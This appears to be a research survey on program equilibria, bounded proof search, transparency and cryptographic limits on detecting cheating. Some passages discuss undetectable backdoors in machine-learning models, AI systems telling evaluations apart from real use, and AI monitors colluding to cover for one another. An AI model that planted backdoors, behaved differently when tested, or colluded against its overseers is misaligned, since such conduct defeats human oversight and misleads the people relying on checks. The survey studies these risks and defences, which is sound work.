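The difficulty comes entirely from how CupodTrollBot compares the two texts. Suppose its owner replaces the proof search with an ordinary text comparison. For large k, the new program acts the same as the old one against every opponent. But S can now prove that the new program cooperates with DUPOC(k) by recording the text comparison, which stops at the first difference. For large k, DUPOC(k) finds this short proof and cooperates. DUPOC(k) may therefore defect against one program and cooperate with another even though the two never act differently.

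### How long is a proof of consistency?

Con(n) is the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols derives a contradiction. The outcome of DUPOC(k) against CupodTrollBot depends on the length, in symbols, of the shortest proof of Con(n) in S when n is close to k.

To see why, suppose that DUPOC(k) finds its proof. S has then shown, in at most k symbols, that it has no proof of at most k symbols that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k). But a contradiction implies everything, so a few extra lines, mostly needed to write out the number k, would turn a proof of a contradiction into a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k). S has therefore also shown that it has no proof of a contradiction up to a length slightly below k. Duclaux and colleagues calculate that S proves Con(n) for an n that falls short of k by at most a multiple of lg k, in a proof that exceeds k symbols by at most a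 multiple of (lg k)².

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove Con(n) for all n at once. It can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking a finite number of strings, but a proof that checks them all has exponential length. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what is known about shorter proofs. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than zero, and asked whether polynomially many would suffice. Pudlák later proved that they do. He also raised the lower bound to a constant multiple of n/(log n)² for a proof system with a convenient rule for naming objects.

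The budget in DUPOC's match falls between these limits. Take n to be one million, with exponents and constants chosen only for illustration. If ε were ½, Friedman's limit would be 1,000 symbols. The improved limit, with a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, would be about 2,500. If the polynomial in the upper limit were n², it would allow a trillion. The outcome of the match depends on whether a million symbols are enough. Even a proof of length 2n, which a complexity theorist would consider excellent, would be too long if both programs have the same budget.

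Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and believe it is still open. It affects nine of the 78 pairs they can form from their twelve programs, counting each program paired with a copy of itself. All nine include DUPOC(k) or CIMCIC(k), the two programs that cooperate only if they find a proof. In all nine, if the certificates don't fit the budget, the partner cooperates and DUPOC(k) or CIMCIC(k) defects.

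One of these partners runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, so this partner cooperates with DUPOC(k). To verify this, DUPOC(k) would have to prove within its budget that its own search against DefectBot fails. People can see at once that the search fails because they trust S to be sound, but proving it is another bounded consistency problem for DUPOC(k).

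The problem also affects DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) in systems that lack the exchange symmetry. For either (C,C) or (D,D) to occur, one program would have to prove, within k symbols, that the other's search with budget k fails. Neither can happen unless the system has a surprisingly short proof of its own bounded consistency. This argument makes (D,C) the likely outcome in these systems too, but doesn't prove it.

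### Giving DUPOC a larger budget

If the proof is too long for the budget, the obvious remedy is to increase the budget. Suppose DUPOC has budget K and its partner keeps the smaller budget k. Duclaux and colleagues don't work out this case, but we can draw some conclusions about it from the known limits on proofs of consistency.

Against CupodTrollBot, a polynomial increase in the budget should be enough. S can prove that DUPOC(K) is not CUPOD(k), so a proof that they are the same program would give a contradiction only slightly longer than k. By Pudlák's upper limit, S can rule out such a contradiction in polynomially many symbols. If K is at least that large, DUPOC(K) finds the certificate and both programs cooperate. But the proofs of Duclaux and colleagues are trees, and Pudlák warns that putting a proof into tree form may lengthen it exponentially, so someone would have to confirm that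 his limit holds for their S.

CUPOD(k) is a harder partner, because a proof that DUPOC(K) defects would be a reason for CUPOD(k) to defect. Make the following assumptions:

- Proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols, and S is sound.
- S can show that a given string of at most k symbols is not the proof CUPOD(k) is looking for, using a number of symbols polynomial in k.
- Friedman's lower limit applies to S.
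- K = 100^k, and k is large.

A complete record of a failed search by CUPOD(k) has about 50^k symbols times a polynomial in k, which is less than K. If CUPOD(k) cooperates, this record proves it within DUPOC(K)'s budget, so DUPOC(K) cooperates too. If CUPOD(k) defects, DUPOC(K) also defects, because it is unexploitable. The outcome is therefore (C,C) or (D,D), and it is (D,D) only if CUPOD(k) finds a proof of at most k symbols that DUPOC(K) defects.

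If DUPOC's code gives K in digits, CUPOD(k) cannot find a proof that DUPOC(K) defects, because K alone takes up more than k symbols. But DUPOC's owner might abbreviate K to "100 to the power k". A k-symbol proof that DUPOC(K) defects would then show that a search with budget K finds nothing. Polynomially many further symbols would extend it to a proof in S of Con(n) for some n close to K. But a proof of Con(n) needs roughly K^ε symbols, or 100^(εk), which is more than any polynomial in k once k is large. CUPOD(k) therefore finds no proof of defection and cooperates, and DUPOC(K) cooperates too.

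So under these assumptions, an exponentially larger budget for DUPOC does restore cooperation. Exchanging C and D gives the result for the opposite case, in which CUPOD has the exponentially larger budget:

| Budgets | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC's is exponentially larger | cooperates, gets 2 | cooperates, gets 2 |
| Equal | defects, gets 3 | cooperates, gets 0 |
| CUPOD's is exponentially larger | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 |

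DUPOC's owner gets a payoff of 3 with equal budgets but only 2 with the larger budget, because DUPOC can then verify CUPOD's cooperation and has to reciprocate. An owner who expected to meet only CUPOD(k) would turn down the larger budget even if it were free.

It also takes a lot of computation. For k = 1,000, K has 2,001 digits. DUPOC(K) could avoid searching through all strings of up to K symbols by first running CUPOD(k) and writing down the record, but this takes at least as long as CUPOD's own search through about 50^1,000 strings. The argument may overstate the budget that DUPOC needs, because it uses the full record as the proof, and a cleverer proof might be much shorter.

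A partner may also search for proofs in a stronger system than DUPOC's. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a system T has no polynomial-length proofs that T plus the axiom "T is consistent" is free of short contradictions. If he is right, no polynomial increase in the budget would let a DUPOC that reasons in S certify that a search in this stronger system fails. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what a similar conjecture would mean for someone who accepts only a weak system. Any proof one could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so it might not convince her that looking for contradictions is pointless. Nobody is likely to settle these conjectures soon. Pudlák points out that proving his conjecture for a sufficiently weak system would also prove that P and NP differ.

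### PrudentBot with a budget

PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It needs the stronger system PA+1 for the second proof. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a proof budget exists.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a bounded PrudentBot exists and define it as PrudentBot(k), the program that carries out both tests in S with budget k. Its behavior depends on the bounded consistency problem. They calculate its matches with fourteen programs, including a copy of itself. If the failure certificates don't fit within the budget, PrudentBot(k) defects in all fourteen matches, as DefectBot would. If they do fit, it cooperates with DUPOC(k), CIMCIC(k), its own copy and one program that simulates its opponents. Nobody knows whether it cooperates with any of these programs.

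When PrudentBot(k) plays DUPOC(k), it cannot prove that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, so it defects. DUPOC(k) then defects too, and each owner gets 1 instead of 2. This outcome is worse than that of DUPOC's match with CUPOD(k), because here the missing proof hurts both owners.

Duclaux and colleagues remark that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. This is true as long as every program must use S, but a program with a budget could use two systems. Let S+1 be S with the extra axiom that S is consistent, and let PrudentBot(k) use S+1 for the DefectBot test. Its match with DUPOC(k) would then seem to go as follows:

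1. S+1 has a single general proof that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot for every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write k.
2. For large k this fits into the budget, so DUPOC(k) passes the test, and S can prove that it does.
3. A short proof in S that both programs cooperate would then make both cooperate.
4. S can prove step 3 for all large k at once, so by the bounded Löb theorem both programs cooperate.

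This PrudentBot would still defect against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test. The argument is only a sketch, and no proof assistant has checked it. If it is correct, the original solution for PrudentBot also works with budgets. The original limitation also remains, because testing a partner that searches for proofs in S+1 would require an even stronger system.

### The other problems from 2022

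Duclaux and colleagues address four of the ten open problems in the 2022 paper:

| Question | Answer in their system |
|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) | (D,C) at every budget |
| CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k) | (C,C), (D,D) or (C,D) for large k, depending on which certificates fit |
| DUPOC(k) against DIMCID(k) | (D,D) for large k |
| A bounded PrudentBot | exists, but its cooperation depends on certificates |

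The argument that DIMCID(k) defects against CooperateBot for large k works for any opponent, because a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects makes it defect whoever it is playing. It therefore defects against DUPOC(k). The claim that it cooperates is false and has no proof, so DUPOC(k) defects too.

Critch and colleagues identified three possible outcomes for CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), and which one occurs is still undecided. If CIMCIC(k) can prove that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD(k) can prove that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect. If neither finds its proof, CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding either proof would also yield an unusually short proof in S of S's own bounded consistency.

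Another of the ten problems seems to require failure certificates. Critch and colleagues add a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. They ask for a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it can prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. The program starts its second search only after the first has failed, so any proof that it defects must include a proof that the first search failed. Duclaux and colleagues do not address this problem.

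### What Lean checked

Duclaux and colleagues prove in Lean a definite outcome for 69 of the 78 pairs. For the other nine, they prove what happens if the certificates fit and what happens if they don't. The proofs have no gaps and use only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers who trust Lean and the logic library the project builds on therefore don't have to check the roughly 11,000 theorems and lemmas themselves. But they do have to confirm that ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, mean what the paper claims, because Lean cannot check this. The paper cites earlier literature for Friedman's lower limit.

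The paper is still a preprint, so this machine check matters more than it would for a refereed article. The result for DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) depends least on that check, because it requires only that S is sound and that exchanging C and D preserves the length of proofs. A reader can verify both conditions by hand.

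## What is a promise worth if breaking it cannot be detected?

DUPOC(k) defects against some partners because it cannot prove that they will cooperate, but it has their complete source code. Agents often know less about each other. For instance, someone who uses a language model over the internet can send it questions but cannot inspect its network. If a partner could switch to a defecting program without any change that we could observe, its promise to cooperate would seem worthless.

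Duclaux and colleagues formalize this idea as a theorem. In their model, each program receives a signal that depends on its opponent's program, rather than receiving the source code itself. Several programs may produce the same signal. If every program produces a different signal, the players have the same information as in the open-source game. If all programs produce the same signal, submitting a program is equivalent to choosing C or D directly.

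A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program they might submit, every signal that program might receive, and every action they could take, they have a replacement program that takes that action on receiving that signal and gives the opponent the same signal as the original.

The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Suppose that Alice's program and Bob's program are in equilibrium and that Bob's program plays C:

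1. Bob has a replacement program that plays D on the signal he receives about Alice's program, and that looks the same to Alice's program as his original did.
2. Alice's program can respond only to its signal. The signal hasn't changed, so neither does her program's move.
3. Bob now defects against the same move as before, which raises his payoff by 1.
4. His original program was therefore not a best reply, so the pair was not in equilibrium.

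The same argument applies to Alice, so both programs defect in every pure equilibrium. Two DefectBots are always in equilibrium, whatever the signals are.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. If only Bob has them, he still defects, by the same four steps. Alice would get 0 by cooperating with him, and she can get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so she defects too.

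The theorem does not cover players who choose their programs at random. If Alice randomises, Bob's program may receive several signals, but his replacement only has to defect on one. The argument still holds if he has a replacement that looks the same and defects on every signal.

Testing a program beforehand may not help, because if Alice sees only how Bob's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Bob can change what it does on all other inputs without her noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter cheating only if a program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction, and they connect this with the worry that AI systems may recognise evaluations. Oesterheld's simulating program meets this condition because its opponent receives the same input in the simulation as in the real interaction.

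The definition is strict because it requires every program to have lookalikes for both actions. If Alice can recognise even one program with certainty, the assumption fails, and the theorem no longer rules out cooperation between two copies of that program. Most real cases probably lie between complete information and none.

### Eight programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues explored this middle ground by computing the equilibria of a small Prisoner's Dilemma and simulating populations that play it. They used CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC(k), CUPOD(k) and four programs that run their opponent against something simple:

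- TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. With the rest, it cooperates if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.

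Their payoffs differ from the ones used so far. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A player still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is now better than mutual defection by 2 instead of 1.

With complete information, the game has three groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate, and each submits DUPOC(k) with probability at least 1/9. In another, they choose at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate with probability 11/18. In the third, they always defect.

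When information is partial, each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. It works out which of them it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. If the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution, it plays C. For example, if DUPOC's version of this rule receives a belief of 70% DUPOC(k) and 30% DefectBot, it cooperates if its caution is 0.7 or less. It can now be exploited, because the opponent may be DefectBot.

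The belief gives the most probability to the opponent's actual program and less to programs that differ more from it. Duclaux and colleagues measured this difference in two ways. One counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that disappears, on average, when an agent sees one program drawn at random from its belief about the opponent. If all eight programs are equally likely at first, the uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. At a transparency of 0.48, 1.56 bits remain, which is about the uncertainty between three equally likely programs.

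The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations all defected completely, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling among four programs, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, for example, moving from 0.47 to 0.48 took the populations from complete defection to complete cooperation.

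These figures assume that the failure certificates DUPOC(k) would need against DBot and EBot don't fit into its budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still prevails at high transparency. But when caution is high, full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between, so there is no single threshold.

The thresholds in the table apply to programs that follow the caution rule, which may well be realistic, but they do not show how much information cooperation requires in general. Unless transparency is exactly 0, the opponent's actual program always has the highest probability in the belief, however slightly. A program that responded only to the likeliest candidate would therefore identify its opponent every time and could play as if it had complete information. So the players in these experiments have no undetectable deviations at any positive transparency.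 Cooperation breaks down at low transparency because the caution rule adds up probabilities and ignores which candidate is likeliest.

Duclaux and colleagues want to discourage cooperation in their motivating case, a group of AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Cooperating there would mean covering for each other, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest limiting what the systems can learn about each other.

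### Programs that differ in ways nobody can find

So far, "undetectable" has meant that the opponent receives exactly the same signal whether or not the promise is broken. This never happens when the opponent sees the complete source code, because different programs have different texts. But a difference in the text is useful only to an opponent who can work out how it changes what the program does.

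*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that detecting a backdoor is infeasible for some models. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The classifier is as accurate on ordinary applications as an honestly trained one, so the bank's accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

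A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no test that runs in polynomial time can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones by more than a negligible margin. "Negligible" means that as a security parameter n grows (roughly, the length of the key), the margin eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. They have two main results:

- If the examiner can only run the classifier, an undetectable backdoor is possible in any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ.
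- If the examiner has the complete network and the training data, undetectable backdoors are still possible for two particular training methods. One is called random Fourier features, and the other trains a simple kind of network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the method faithfully and tampers only with its random numbers.

The second result depends on unproven but widely used assumptions. For random Fourier features, the assumption is that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For the simple network, the assumption is that a computer cannot feasibly find a large, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

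Neither of these training methods produces anything like a modern language model. An attacker may also have less control than the company in the example. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure must learn the secret trigger rule from those labelled examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

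This result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. It also gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to trust another player's agent. Bob trains his own agent, so he can set its random numbers or edit its weights directly, and Kaneko's theorem covers neither case.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

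An undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed without first being found. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (so that results wrap around at n) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The random numbers cancel, leaving x + y, and the program never receives the original question. Each attempt uses three answers, each with a 15% chance of error, so at most about 45% of attempts can fail. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, which is almost certainly right. A backdoor that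 works only on particular questions is useless if the user never asks them.

The method needs a task in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These are conditions on the task, so an attacker cannot violate them by building a more malicious model.

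The 2022 paper discusses some cruder remedies. The user can train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors survive this. The user can also add random noise to each input, but this works only if they know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. An attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

None of this transfers easily to cooperation. The decision to cooperate with a given opponent is probably not close to a linear function of the opponent's code. Alice can also clean only her own copy of Bob's agent. For this to help, Bob would have to run the cleaned version, and he wouldn't want to if he planted the backdoor.

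### From backdoors to broken promises

The backdoor theorems are about classifiers, and neither paper by Goldwasser and colleagues discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, so we have to infer what the theorems imply for cooperation.

Suppose Bob can submit either an honest network that cooperates with Alice or a backdoored one that defects when its input contains his key. Alice's program examines the network, then cooperates with probability p if it is honest and p − d if it is backdoored, so d measures how well the program distinguishes the two. If Bob cooperates, he gets 2 when Alice's program cooperates and 0 when it defects. If he defects, he gets 3 or 1. His expected payoff is therefore 2p with the honest network and 1 + 2(p − d) with the backdoored one, so he does better by cheating whenever d is less than ½.

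If the backdoor is undetectable, d is negligible, because otherwise Alice's program would be a feasible test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. Bob then gains almost exactly 1 by cheating, as he would if Alice received the same signal whether or not he cheated. Bob would do better by cheating even if Alice's check were fairly good. If it rejected 40% of backdoored networks and no honest ones, he would expect 2.2 from cheating and 2 from honesty. With the payoffs used by Duclaux and colleagues, d would only have to reach one third to deter him.

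The inference depends on several conditions:

- The theorem has to cover Bob's kind of agent. If Alice can read the complete network, this currently means one of the two training methods above.
- The cryptographic assumption has to be true, and Alice must not learn the key.
- Alice has to rely on what she can work out from the agent in feasible time, with no other evidence about how Bob made it.
- Bob has to get the key into his agent's input during the real match, and Alice must be unable to predict that input.

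The last of these fails in the basic open-source game, where the only input to Bob's program is the program Alice wrote. If Bob's network runs quickly and doesn't choose at random, Alice can run it on that input beforehand and see whether it defects. A backdoor helps Bob only if the match includes an input Alice doesn't control, such as a message from him or data that arrive later. Most real dealings between agents include such an input, but the basic game does not.

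The backdoor theorems also do not make DUPOC(k) exploitable, since there is no proof that a defecting network cooperates, but they may keep it from cooperating with honest partners. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) point out that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying that no small change to a classifier's input alters its answer. Suppose a training method's honest classifiers had this property, but somebody could plant undetectable backdoors in its output. No feasible procedure could then certify the honest classifiers, because the certificate would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. An honest network's owner may therefore be unable to show Alice, from the network alone, that it would cooperate whatever Bob adds to the input. Alice can accept uncertified networks and risk exploitation, or refuse them and lose the gains from cooperating with the honest ones.

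Programs with simple code do not have this problem, because an exception added to a two-line program would be visible in its code. Bob can deviate undetected only if a program that behaves differently can pass for the one he promised to submit. Short, readable programs can therefore still cooperate even if backdoors in neural networks are common.

### Catching a cheat afterwards

If Bob defects in a repeated game, Alice can respond in later rounds, so she may not need to examine his program. But she can respond only if she notices that he defected.

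Alice can deter Bob from defecting without noticing every defection. Suppose both players use the grim trigger strategy, with later rounds weighted by γ as before, and Alice notices a defection with probability d. By defecting once, Bob gains 1 now. With probability d, he then gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round, a total discounted loss of γ/(1 − γ). So Bob does not expect to gain by defecting if dγ/(1 − γ) is at least 1, that is, if γ is at least 1/(1 + d).

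If Alice notices every defection, this gives the familiar threshold of ½. If she notices one in ten, γ must be at least 0.91, and if she notices one in a hundred, 0.99. So even a poor check can support cooperation between patient players, but if d is 0, no amount of patience is enough. (The calculation assumes that Alice never punishes an innocent partner. False alarms would make cooperation worth less.)

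Maymin (2026) argues in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* that collusion depends on whether firms can feasibly detect cheating on a price-fixing agreement. Each firm can earn more by secretly undercutting the others. The others see their sales fall, but weaker demand could also be the cause. In Maymin's model, firms observe all prices and sales but not the state of demand. Deciding whether these data are consistent with the agreement is NP-hard, so a fast general method for doing it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. If P equals NP, firms can detect cheating and collude. If not, Maymin argues, threats of punishment are not credible and markets stay competitive.

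The title of Maymin's paper claims more than this argument supports. As Maymin says, the second half needs the additional assumption, strictly stronger than P ≠ NP, that no feasible method can detect cheating noticeably better than a coin toss on the data a market actually produces.

His own proof of hardness shows why we shouldn't take this for granted. It translates a satisfiability problem into a market. Each clause of the formula becomes a firm, and each assignment of true and false to the variables becomes a possible state of demand. A firm sells one extra unit if the state of demand satisfies its clause. The firms have agreed to charge one fixed price. If every firm makes the extra sale, some state of demand explains the figures exactly when the formula has a solution.

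But prices in this market are public, so anyone can detect cheating by checking whether every firm charged the agreed price. Some state of demand must also have produced the sales, even if that state is hard to find. The difficult cases in the proof are lists of sales figures that might be impossible, and a real market never produces impossible figures.

Maymin argues that his stronger assumption holds for almost all markets, because easy ones need a special structure. He conjectures that he has identified every such structure but does not prove it. His comparison of this assumption to the ones cryptographers make seems weak, because cryptographers deliberately generate hard problems, whereas nobody designs a market to make cheating hard to detect. Firms in a cartel would pick an agreement that is easy to monitor, such as a fixed public price.

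### Visible cheating and hard punishments

Even when everyone sees the cheating, the players have to work out how to respond. The folk theorem, a group of results about repeated games, guarantees many equilibria in which players follow a plan and punish anyone who departs from it. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) asked how hard it is to find such an equilibrium.

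An earlier method finds an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated two-player game in polynomial time. For three or more players, "The Myth of the Folk Theorem" proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. This class includes discrete versions of finding a fixed point, a point that a function maps to itself, and most researchers expect its hardest problems to be intractable. The paper also proves that calculating the harshest punishment two players can impose on a third is NP-hard.

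The main proof takes a one-shot game, adds an onlooker, and repeats it. In each round, the onlooker names one player and suggests a different action for that player. If that action would have earned the player more, the player pays the onlooker the difference, and if it would have earned less, the onlooker pays the player. The players can keep the onlooker from profiting only if none of them could have done better by changing actions, which means they are playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding equilibria of the repeated game would therefore give a fast method for finding equilibria of the one-shot game, a problem believed to be intractable even with two players.

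Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but reject the conclusion. If we care about computation because the players have limited computers, they argue, we should apply the same limits to cheats. They allow only strategies and deviations that run in polynomial time, and they let players remember information from earlier rounds. If public-key encryption is secure, an approximate equilibrium can then be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. It works as follows:

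1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
2. If one of them departs from it, the others exchange a secret random number. They have no private channel, so they encrypt it and send it through their moves in the game.
3. They use the number to coordinate their later moves and punish the cheat forever.

The secrecy matters because some punishments work only if the punishers coordinate in a way the cheat can't predict. A cheat with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and avoid the worst of the punishment, but one limited to feasible computation can't. Halpern and colleagues also give a version in which the keys change often and the punishments are shorter, so the punishers have no reason to give up.

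Cryptography therefore helps cooperation here by making it hard for the cheat to predict the punishment, whereas in the backdoor case it helps the cheat by leaving the hard problem to the other side. But Halpern and colleagues assume that all players see exactly what the others did in each round, so their result doesn't help Alice if she cannot tell that Bob defected.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) also avoids the hardness result, by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. In this weaker equilibrium, players may coordinate through shared randomness, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require any of these workarounds, because it has two players and the harshest punishment is to defect, which takes no calculation.

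### Who chooses the hard cases?

An NP-hard problem may be easy in nearly all the cases that arise in practice. Borgs and colleagues prove that some three-player games are hard, but they constructed those games for the proof. Halpern and colleagues mention an algorithm by Andersen and Conitzer that finds equilibria with high probability when payoffs are drawn at random, although it applies to games where payoffs are averaged over the long run, without discounting later rounds.

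The backdoor results are better supported. For random Fourier features, a method that detected the backdoors would also solve the hardest cases of the lattice problems, so typical backdoors are hard to detect if those cases are hard to solve. Bob also chooses his own agent, and if he intends to cheat, he will choose one that is hard to examine.

An honest Bob has the opposite incentive, to make his program easy to check. He can submit short code, avoid unnecessary inputs and use a standard template. If readable programs can do the job, Alice has reason to be suspicious of an unreadable one. But if the job needs a neural network, honest owners will submit unreadable programs too, and her suspicion will often be wrong.

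Such an owner could try to prove how the network was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this in the 2022 paper for cases where the training method is standard. The owner proves that the training ran correctly. The random numbers it uses come from the examiner or from several servers, at least one of which is honest, so the owner cannot hide a backdoor in those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also doesn't yet cover owners who contribute expertise as well as computing power, because there is then no agreed procedure to check the training against.

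## What changes when checking has a price?

An agent may be able to check its partner and still decide that the check isn't worthwhile. This decision doesn't arise in the program equilibria discussed so far, because completing a check doesn't reduce the payoff of the program's owner. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer know of only one exception in research on program equilibrium, Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008).

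### Paying for time

In Fortnow's model, players may submit any program, including one that never halts, and each program receives the source code of both programs. A player whose program takes t steps gets the usual payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1, and a player whose program never halts gets 0. Fortnow suggested δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of 2008. With this value, a billion steps reduce the payoff by 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by 63%.

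Suppose a search is certain to end in mutual cooperation after t steps. The search is worth 2δᵗ, while defecting at once is worth about 1, so searching is better only if it takes fewer than about 690 billion steps. An exhaustive search through 10⁹⁰ strings would reduce any payoff to practically nothing. In a similar example from Fortnow, a chess win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1, and a player who searches every possible continuation ends up with less than one who resigns immediately.

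Fortnow's main theorem is that a small penalty for time rules out few outcomes. It applies to games with non-negative payoffs in which each player can get more than their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold them with a single action. For any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs, some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to it if δ is close enough to 1. The programs compare texts and play the agreed actions if the texts are as expected. Otherwise, they run the opponent's program and play whatever is worst for the opponent.

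The theorem can fail if one player has nothing to gain. Fortnow gives this example, with Player 1 choosing the row:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | (1,5) | (1,4) |
| D | (0,1) | (1,1) |

If computation time doesn't reduce payoffs, the players can reach payoffs of (1,3) in equilibrium. Player 2 plays R, and Player 1 plays U with probability 2/3 and D otherwise. To keep Player 2 from switching to L, Player 1's program reads Player 2's program and always plays D if it isn't the agreed one. But Player 1 can never get more than 1 in this game, and can get 1 by playing U without reading anything. If reading time is deducted from Player 1's payoff, Player 1 therefore stops reading. Player 2 can then switch to L without being punished, so no equilibrium has payoffs near (1,3).

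### Paying for complexity

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) accounts for more than the time a computation takes. In its machine games, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. A complexity function assigns each machine and input a number, which can represent running time, memory, program length or use of randomness. A player's utility depends on everybody's actions and on the complexity of everybody's machines. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, using these utilities. They include the complexity of running the chosen machine but not the computation needed to work out which machine is best.

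Halpern and Pass illustrate the difference with a player who must say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Under ordinary game theory, which ignores the cost of computation, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. But if the computation costs more than $1, the player should decline. DUPOC's owner faces much the same choice, since verified cooperation yields 2 and defecting without checking yields at least 1.

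Some machine games have no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose that a player loses 2 points for using a machine that randomises and 1 point for using any other machine. Against any given opponent, some single action does at least as well as a random choice and loses the player one point less, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed actions, at least one of them could do better by switching, so no pair of machines is in equilibrium.

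Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if the players choose from finitely many deterministic machines, choosing at random among them is free, and the game's payoffs and probabilities are computable. They also mention Robert Aumann's interpretation of such an equilibrium, in which each player uses one fixed machine and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about which machine it is.

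Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, show that when players can take only a fixed number of computational steps, an equilibrium may not exist even when randomisation is free. They suggest that this may help explain "computational arms races", in which more computing time or a faster algorithm always gives some player a reason to change strategy.

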